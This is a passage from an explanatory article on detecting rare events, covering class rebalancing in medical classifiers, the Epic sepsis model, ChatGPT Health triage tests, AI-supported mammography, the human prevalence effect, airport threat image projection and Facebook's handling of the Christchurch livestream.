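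Shifting the boundary can also undo part of the harm from having few examples. Overfitting leaves the boundary too close to the rare class and tilts it in the wrong direction. The method that Lyu and colleagues analysed corrects only the first error, because it moves the boundary without changing its direction. In theory, the benefit depends on how strong the disease's signal is. If the signal is strong, the model does well without any adjustment. If it is moderate, an unadjusted model misses almost every rare case, while a well-adjusted one misses almost none. If it is weak, no adjustment does much better than guessing, and improving the model requires more examples or better measurements.

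None of these remedies reveals a hidden subgroup. Repeating every pneumothorax image ten times would still leave four images with drains for every one without. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the untreated cases but cause many more false alarms, because the network is poor at ranking those cases above images with no pneumothorax. The direct remedy is to label the subgroup, collect more examples of it and measure its sensitivity separately.

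Reweighting can harm a subgroup that designers want to protect. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test a common fairness method that weights each example as if group and disease were unrelated. In one scenario, a minority made up 20% of patients and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The method gave ill members of the minority a weight of about 0.8. Their miss rate rose by six percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 minority members, while overall accuracy barely changed. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority.

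The simulation assumed accurate diagnoses. If doctors screen a minority group less often, its recorded disease rate will be too low, and the same method may partly correct that error.

### Whether rebalancing improves detection

Critics argue that resampling and weighting spoil a model's calibration without helping it tell ill patients from healthy ones. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, 17% of the patients who score 17% turn out to be ill.

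*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest clinical evidence, from ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. It compares models trained on the original data with models trained on versions rebalanced to equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. Rebalancing typically lowered AUC slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01, and every rebalancing method increased the errors in predicted probabilities.

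One of their datasets contained 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes. Oversampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but made the model overstate the odds of diabetes about 26-fold. Changing the class ratio from 96:4 to 1:1 should inflate the odds 24-fold, so the change in base rate explains nearly all of the overstatement.

In one partial exception, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 in a dataset of more than 3.6 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, but made calibration much worse. The study tested only full rebalancing, and milder rebalancing might do less damage.

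Recalibration, which fits a correction to the scores using separate data, may repair the harm resampling does to predicted rates. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted and observed rates on five datasets. The gap was 0.052 with no resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE, and 0.186 with undersampling. SMOTE creates artificial patients by blending real ones. Recalibrating the SMOTE models cut their gap to 0.021. But Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. Andersen and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation study in which recalibration did not fully repair the damage.

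Undersampling is especially risky when the disease is very rare. Liu's most imbalanced dataset had only 34 positive cases, so balancing it left about 50 training examples, and the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Training on a balanced sample of the same size gave almost the same result, which suggests that losing data caused most of the increase.

The best counter-evidence comes from Musayev's *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026). Across 45 tasks, SMOTE resampling combined with an adjusted threshold raised the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, by 0.076. Adjusting the threshold alone raised it by 0.059, so resampling itself added less than 0.02.

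| Type of model | Gain in F1 from moving the threshold | Gain from SMOTE and moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |

Only the neural network benefited from the resampling. Moving the threshold alone did better for the other three types. Thirty of the 45 tasks used synthetic data, so the size of these gains may be different in patients, but they show that resampling shouldn't be ruled out in every case.

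Moving the threshold also has limits. In Musayev's tests, it helped most when there were 15 to 40 common cases for each rare one, and its benefit fell by more than half beyond 100 to 1. A likely reason is that, at such high ratios, the data used to choose the threshold contain too few rare cases to show where it should be.

Giving a rare class more weight during training can produce a worse classifier, even when the results are judged by the same weights. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and counted pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other findings. They compared this with ordinary training followed by an adjustment of the scores, and judged both by the 99-to-1 weighting. Ordinary training with later adjustment did better in every run and at every stage of training. They argue that heavy weights push most uncertain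 cases towards a high score, so learning to separate a 20% risk from a 60% risk improves the training score very little, and the model learns less about the difference.

*Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that training with unequal penalties for errors does not in general lead to the most accurate classifier. The proof uses a case where the probability of disease is just under one half. "Healthy" is then the more accurate answer, but the weighted penalty favours "ill". When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a doctor would also want the answer "ill", so the proof does not settle the matter against weighting.

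For most medical classifiers, the evidence favours training on the original data, checking the calibration and then setting the threshold by how much harm each type of error does. Resampling is worth using if it improves results on untouched data. Otherwise, the time is better used to find more examples of the cases the model misses.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

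The Epic Sepsis Model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, but only about one alert in eight was correct. Its AUC was 0.63. A different alert threshold could only have reduced misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

The patients the model caught were not always the ones who most needed an alert. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. As with the chest drains, a patient doctors are already treating counts the same towards sensitivity as one they have overlooked.

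Epic disputed the findings. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The researchers said Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone, which they considered too imprecise. A billing code records a diagnosis that someone made, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have no code. If the model also gave no alert, a test based on codes would count that as correct.

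The 2021 figures come from an early version of the model at one hospital. Epic revised the model in 2022, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. More than half of US hospitals were using the model by the time a later study examined its performance at several health systems. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A higher base rate normally makes a larger share of alerts correct, so the weaker results probably reflect patients who are harder to tell apart. Someone with cancer, for example, may have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis.

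### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well it judged the urgency of medical problems. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether they faced obstacles to care, and whether someone close to them had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Three doctors had first rated the cases independently on a four-level urgency scale, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

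In cases with one correct answer, the chatbot did best when the urgency was intermediate. It was right in 93% of cases that called for an appointment within weeks and 77% of those that called for one within 24 to 48 hours, but in only 35% of cases that needed no care and 48% of emergencies.

The widely reported 52% miss rate for emergencies comes from two medical scenarios. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies and reported those results separately.

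| Emergency | Responses | Advised less urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |
| All six | 192 | 33 |

Sensitivity was 83% over all six but only 12.5% for asthma. The overall figure is almost the same as in the worked example with the hidden subgroup. These figures don't estimate how often the chatbot misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the scenarios and the 32 responses to each one describe essentially the same patient.

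The chatbot's explanations show which findings it relied on. The asthma patient had a low oxygen level and a raised carbon dioxide level, which together with weak airflow suggest that breathing may soon fail. In several responses, the chatbot instead stressed that the patient could still speak in full sentences. This is true of most people with mild asthma, so a model relying on learned base rates would naturally use it. All five misses in ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, occurred when the case included test results. In some responses, the chatbot named the condition correctly but treated normal potassium or kidney readings as reassuring.

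A peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* suggested that the missed emergencies probably reflected the distribution of the training data. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. A tendency to choose the middle of the triage scale fits both the missed emergencies and the excess caution better than a simple tendency to assume that patients are well, which would not explain why the chatbot recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that needed none.

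Details that did not reduce the danger also affected a separate safety feature, a banner that directs suicidal users to crisis support. In one scenario, a patient had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that added laboratory values and vital signs. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable, comments that played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%.

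The main objection is to the format of the prompts, which told the chatbot to use only the information given, choose one of four letters and answer even if it would normally ask a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that language models behave differently when they must pick a letter than when they write freely. It cites evidence from open models that internal features linked to medical content respond to the patient's story but are inactive when the model chooses its letter. In a real conversation, the chatbot could also ask the asthma patient whether the inhaler was still helping.

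This is a good reason not to treat 52% as the failure rate in ordinary use, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of the asthma result. In the published examples, the written explanations gave the same advice as the letters, and the chatbot recognised all 128 textbook emergencies despite the rigid format. The format could still matter more in less obvious cases, so the best check would be to run the same asthma case as an open conversation and have doctors rate the advice without knowing which format produced it.

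Other systems have done better in similar tests. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of a tool for doctors leaned towards caution. The ChatGPT Health results are for the version available from 9 to 11 January 2026.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not reveal which cases it has missed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 responses that underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, so a rule that sent only uncertain answers to a person would have caught none of these errors. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all rated responses.

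### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening has the same problem as the sepsis model, because a woman whose scan looks clear normally has no further tests to check the result. Doctors later find some missed cancers as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. A large Swedish trial used interval cancers to compare screening with and without AI.

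*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most of these scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The AI acted partly as a filter, because a low score removed the second reader.

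| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Harmless scans correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives interval-cancer rates that amount to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it was not. This is good evidence that removing many second readings did not let through a large number of extra cancers.

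The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the trial counted cancers found at screening as caught and only those that appeared between screenings (interval cancers) as missed. Under that definition, the reported figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. AI support therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000.

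If all the extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some were probably slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have found, and earlier treatment may or may not help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds could help distinguish these possibilities, because finding tumours earlier should leave fewer to find next time.

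Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses, because a fast-growing tumour may have been too small to see, or absent, at screening. Random assignment makes such cases about equally common in both groups, so they distort the comparison between the groups much less than they distort either group's estimated sensitivity.

The kind of cancer missed matters as much as the number. According to epocrates, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types. Without this breakdown, a lower total could have hidden an increase in the most dangerous misses.

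The trial also reported results for women with extremely dense breasts, whom doctors already knew to be difficult to screen. Dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. Sensitivity for these women was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). AI seems to have helped them, but screening with AI still missed 29% of their cancers, compared with about 20% for the AI group as a whole.

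## Human searchers and rare targets

Many automated detectors rely on a person to catch what they miss, such as the operator in Uber's test car or the radiologist who reads a scan that software has scored as low-risk. That person also sees mostly harmless cases, and people learn base rates from experience much as classifiers do. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

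### From the laboratory to the clinic

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005. Volunteers searched displays that loosely resembled baggage X-rays and reported whether each contained a target. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

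Wolfe and other researchers later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better on that set. Some of the improvement carried over to the fifth set, although practice might explain part of that.

The rarity of each kind of object matters too. Players of the game Airport Scanner search simulated X-rays for 78 kinds of banned item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also get less practice with the rarest items, so their low expectation of seeing them may not explain the whole gap.

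The best evidence from medicine is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single test session.

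| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans flagged | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists had missed 15 cancers during normal work. All six readers in the test session found seven of them, so those seven were clearly visible. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a real patient depends on them, which would make the true effect larger. But people may also look harder when they know they are being scored. Other evidence is mixed. A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists, which Fleck and Mitroff cite, found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses even among novices,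 possibly because its task was fairly easy.

### Stopping early, wanting more evidence or pressing the wrong key

Wolfe and his co-authors proposed that searchers get used to finding nothing and stop looking too early. Searchers might instead look just as thoroughly but need more evidence before they call something a target. Or they might press the "nothing there" key out of habit and recognise the target a moment too late.

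Fleck and Mitroff tested the last explanation by asking 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed by the other group before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
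| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people corrected nearly two thirds of their own misses, so they must have seen those tools. After corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. But the group had only ten people, so a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explained missed tumours, because their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Airport screeners work at closer to the volunteers' speed, taking about three to five seconds per bag, and Fleck and Mitroff recommended letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt.

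Later experiments showed that a correction key does not always solve the problem. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct their answers in a more realistic baggage search, but people still missed more targets when they were rare. Wolfe and Van Wert also tested searches with targets in 98% of bags. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reprints their finding that false alarms rose although people did not answer "target" any faster, so haste does not easily explain the increase. In other experiments, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the only remedy that worked was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. This remedy also increased false alarms.

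A change in threshold leaves a recognisable pattern in the errors. Psychologists separate a searcher's ability to distinguish targets from other objects, d′, from the threshold, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets found, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, H fell from 90% to 69% as tools became rarer, and F fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. So d′ is about 3.7 in both cases, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4.

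Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold rose sharply when targets were rare, while d′ did not change reliably. Professionals and novices showed no detectable difference. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

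This is good evidence that people do not simply become worse at recognising rare targets. It is weaker evidence about the mental process behind the misses, because a habit of pressing "nothing there" also produces more misses and fewer false alarms. More than one explanation can be true, and a leading model includes one threshold for identifying a target and another for giving up the search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) supports the identification threshold as the explanation for moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

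Under Elkan's cost rule, a searcher should weigh the rarity of targets against the harm of a miss. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rarity and the harm cancel out, and the searcher should raise the alarm whenever the evidence favours a weapon, even slightly. A searcher who responds only to rarity will therefore miss too many targets.

### Several reviewers with the same bias

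Adding reviewers is a poor remedy for missed cases if they all share the same bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51.1% of these cells, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more.

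If each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At the students' 48.9%, it is about 48.4%. Majority votes did reduce misses when cancerous cells made up 25% of the images, because individuals were then right more than half the time.

The voting rule also affects how many targets are missed. If two reviewers each miss 30% of targets independently, and an alarm from either one counts, together they miss only 9%. However, this rule produces more false alarms, and reviewers who see the same stream of harmless cases are unlikely to be fully independent.

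The same bias can enter the automated detector, since people label much of the data that classifiers learn from. If the labellers miss rare cases, the classifier learns to classify those cases as harmless, and a person who checks its output may miss them again because of the same bias.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Real weapons are too rare at airports to keep screeners in practice or to show how many they miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe as a way to measure screeners' performance. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon with the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners immediately learn that the weapon was fictional if they raise the alarm, or that they missed it if they don't, and the software records the result.

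Because the airport knows where every fictional weapon is, it can calculate sensitivity directly. The insertions also make weapons seem more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. British regulations provide for the technique in cabin bag screening. QinetiQ, a contractor that supplies the service, claims in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it improves vigilance and motivation.

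Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting a target rose more when they received feedback after every trial, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that "nothing there" was correct. Feedback on inserted weapons instead draws attention to targets.

A field experiment by Epping and colleagues supports this approach, although it involved blood cells. Workers on a medical labelling platform saw unlabelled images mixed with images whose answers were known, and they received feedback on the known ones. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Raising their share of the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses among the unlabelled images. Asking workers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped, because the researchers could then correct the workers' tendency to score cancerous cells too low.

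Airports can't put a fictional weapon in half of all bags without causing long queues. If they put one in 2% of bags, weapons would still be as rare as the tools that Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31% of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) gives another reason for caution, because inserting known cases into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

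The method also depends on realistic images. If a fictional weapon has an odd colour or edge, screeners can learn to look for the flaw, and their scores will rise even though they are no better at finding real weapons. They may also recognise individual images if the collection is small. Even the way the software blends a weapon into a bag can change how often screeners detect it.

The results from Airport Scanner suggest that people adjust to the frequency of each kind of object, so regular practice with fictional guns may do little to help screeners find a kind of bomb that the image collection omits. The airport's figures would still look good because the test images would come from the same collection.

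*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large collection of threat images that represents the items screeners need to find, and pooling enough results before judging any screener. A screener who catches 40 of 50 fictional weapons has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Differences in how hard the weapons and bags are to read add to this uncertainty.

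Hospitals could use a similar method. No radiologist in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognising an inserted scan during normal work, and the researchers suggested inserting scans routinely as an audit. They had to stop the fictitious patients from receiving official reports, so the practice needs safeguards.

### Reviewing cases that AI has already sorted

An AI system that sorts cases by risk changes the base rate for the people who review them. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and the system puts 54 of those 60 in a high-risk group of 1,000. The miss rates below are assumptions that illustrate what the prevalence effect could do.

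| | Unsorted | Low-risk pile | High-risk pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancers | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Frequency of cancer | 1 in 167 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 19 |
| Assumed share missed by readers | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Cancers missed | 15 | 3 | About 8 |

Sorting reduces total missed cancers from 15 to about 11, but readers would now miss half of the cancers that the system wrongly scored as low-risk.

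Results from real screening programmes offer some reassurance that AI sorting does not reduce the total number of cancers found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) combined studies in which AI sorted scans or decided which ones people would read. Cancer detection was almost unchanged, at 1.02 times the usual rate, and 11% fewer women had to return for further tests. However, the studies had set their thresholds to preserve the usual sensitivity, so the result does not show how sorting affected the readers. The Swedish mammography trial does not show this either, because a low AI score changed both the information a radiologist saw and the number of radiologists reading the scan.

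Experiments show that deliberately wrong advice can sway readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures reflect all rating errors, not just missed cancers, and a system that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually poor.

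The influence was much weaker in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which asked pathology experts whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times. In 38 of those switches, or 7% of all assessments, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The rate would be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the only cases where this error can happen.

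People don't always defer to software more than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists gave a second opinion on scans first read by either an AI system or another person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. But the radiologists dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was also lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

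The timing of the advice also seems to matter. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) cites research in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks were visible from the start. A reader who records a judgement before seeing the AI's score at least has an independent opinion to compare with it.

A wrong "low risk" label therefore probably makes readers miss more cancers, but these experiments do not show how many more they would miss in routine screening, where such errors are rare and readers may have trusted the system for years. The evidence that readers would miss fewer cancers in a high-risk pile, where cancer is more common, is also indirect. In the study by Evans and colleagues, readers did much better when half of the scans showed cancer, but a referred pile might contain only 5%. As a more realistic test, Evans and colleagues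 suggested inserting known cancers both at ordinary screening and at the follow-up stage, where cancer is more common, and comparing how many of them radiologists miss at each stage.

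## Detecting violence and self-harm on online platforms

Large online platforms also use software to choose which cases people review, but their users provide warnings too, by reporting what they see. After a report or a classifier flags a dangerous video or conversation, a reviewer has to look at it in time, and the company has to decide whether to call the police. A case can be missed or dropped at any of these stages, and a better classifier helps only with flagging.

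During the Christchurch attack of 2019, Facebook's software did not recognise the live video as dangerous. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 2026, OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account, but the company decided not to tell the police.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live from a camera on his helmet. Within days, Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, published the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*.

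| Time since the broadcast began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 17 minutes | The live video drew fewer than 200 views and no user reports |
| 29 minutes | A user reported the video for the first time |
| Later | New Zealand police contacted Facebook, which removed the video within minutes, after about 4,000 views in total |
| First 24 hours | Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them |

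Copies of the video were a separate detection problem. Once Facebook had the original, its software compared new uploads with it and stopped about 80% of the copies that the company eventually caught. The rest got through because they looked different. Some people edited the video to defeat the matching software, while others filmed a screen or shared a clip that a website had recut. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well as the picture. Matching could not have helped during the broadcast because there was no earlier copy to compare it with.

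### Why the classifier did not flag the video

The first of Rosen's two reasons was a lack of examples. A video classifier needs many thousands of them. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and ordinary graphic violence, but very few of real attacks filmed by the attacker. The same shortage limits medical classifiers for rare diseases.

The second problem was that the footage resembled livestreams of first-person shooter games, which are common and harmless. Rosen wrote that if the software flagged thousands of those streams, reviewers could miss real videos that Facebook might still be able to report to the emergency services.

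The two explanations call for different remedies. If the classifier has never learned what such an attack looks like, more footage would help. If it can recognise shooting but cannot tell a real attack from a game, engineers need other evidence, such as whether the video comes from a phone's camera or from game-streaming software. It is unclear from Rosen's account how much each problem contributed.

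Facebook hosted millions of live broadcasts a day. For a rough estimate, suppose 1% of them were shooting games and the software flagged them all. Each million broadcasts would then produce 10,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 330 hours, or a day's work for roughly 40 people. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers, so it could probably have checked every false alarm even with several million broadcasts a day.

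The effect on reviewers' attention is a better reason for caution. A reviewer might check game footage for years without seeing an attack, and experiments on rare targets suggest that this reviewer would miss many real attacks. Facebook could have countered this by mixing known examples of real violence into the queue, as airports do with images of fictional weapons.

### How Facebook ranked user reports

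Facebook reviewed reports about live videos first, because the emergency services might still be able to help. In 2018 it extended this priority to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if the user reported them for suicide. The first report on the Christchurch video came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. That report and some later ones gave reasons other than suicide, so Facebook handled them under its other procedures.

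This rule was a hard filter on the order of review. It gave a report of murder in a recent broadcast lower priority than a report of suicide. Putting suicide first made sense as a prevention measure, since a person who has just stopped broadcasting may still be alive and in danger, but an attacker's next victims may also be alive and in danger.

A faster review would have come too late to interrupt the broadcast, because nobody reported it during the 17 minutes it was live. It might have prevented some of the roughly 3,800 later views, but perhaps not the copying, because a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy before anyone alerted Facebook. The lack of reports during the broadcast mattered more than the speed of review. User reports work as a backstop only if someone watching is willing to send one. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, some of them perhaps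 from sympathisers, so there may have been no such person.

Rosen rejected a broadcast delay like those some television stations use. He argued that Facebook could not check millions of broadcasts a day during the delay, and that viewers would see and report emergencies later. The second argument is strong as long as Facebook discovers attacks mainly through user reports. It would be weaker if a classifier could reliably pick out a few hundred broadcasts for people to check first.

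### What changed after Christchurch

Facebook's early changes mostly addressed problems other than detecting a new attack. In May 2019, it began suspending people from Facebook Live after a first serious violation, for example for 30 days, according to Good Morning America. Previously, it had usually blocked only users who kept breaking the rules. The new policy could stop an attacker only if Facebook had already caught him breaking a rule. The company also pledged US$7.5 million for university research on recognising manipulated media after edited copies of the attack video got past its systems, TechCentral reported. This research could slow the spread of a known video but not identify a new attack.

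In September 2019, Facebook said it would obtain first-person footage from police firearms training in Britain and the United States. This change addressed the original miss most directly, because it would give the classifier real examples of gunfire from the shooter's point of view and help it distinguish them from games. However, a police training exercise contains no victims or bystanders and may look quite different from an attack on a mosque.

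Later attackers used Twitch, a streaming service known mainly for video games. In October 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, for about 35 minutes. Twitch said about five people watched live and some 2,200 more saw the recording in the half hour before the company removed it. In May 2022, a gunman broadcast a racist attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch said it stopped the stream less than two minutes after the violence began, but copies spread widely on other sites.

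That is a large improvement, but two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the speed of removal alone does not show whether software or a viewer raised the alarm. Neither case tested Facebook's retrained classifier.

### How often chatbot users show signs of suicidal intent

Normally, no one but the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, so the company has to rely on its own systems to detect danger.

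OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second estimate uses a broader definition, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's May 2026 account of its work on sensitive conversations describes such cases as uncommon but gives no new percentages.

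If one message in 2,000 is concerning, a detector as good as the one in the first worked example would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct alert. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

The same arithmetic makes the estimates unstable. Suppose the true rate is 0.05% and the detector catches every concerning message. If it also wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a count of flagged messages gives a rate of 0.06%. If it wrongly flags five in 10,000, the count gives 0.10%. The reported rate has risen by two thirds with no change in the users. A slightly broader definition of a concerning message can have the same effect, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

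Reading a random sample avoids the detector's errors, but even 10,000 messages give only a rough estimate of how common concerning messages are. A sample that size should contain about five, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. To measure the rate precisely, a company would have to read hundreds of thousands of private messages, a considerable intrusion on its users' privacy.

### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT's responses

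Because real cases are rare, OpenAI also tested its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. One automated test used more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. The October 2025 version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a separate comparison of 630 responses, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in actual use.

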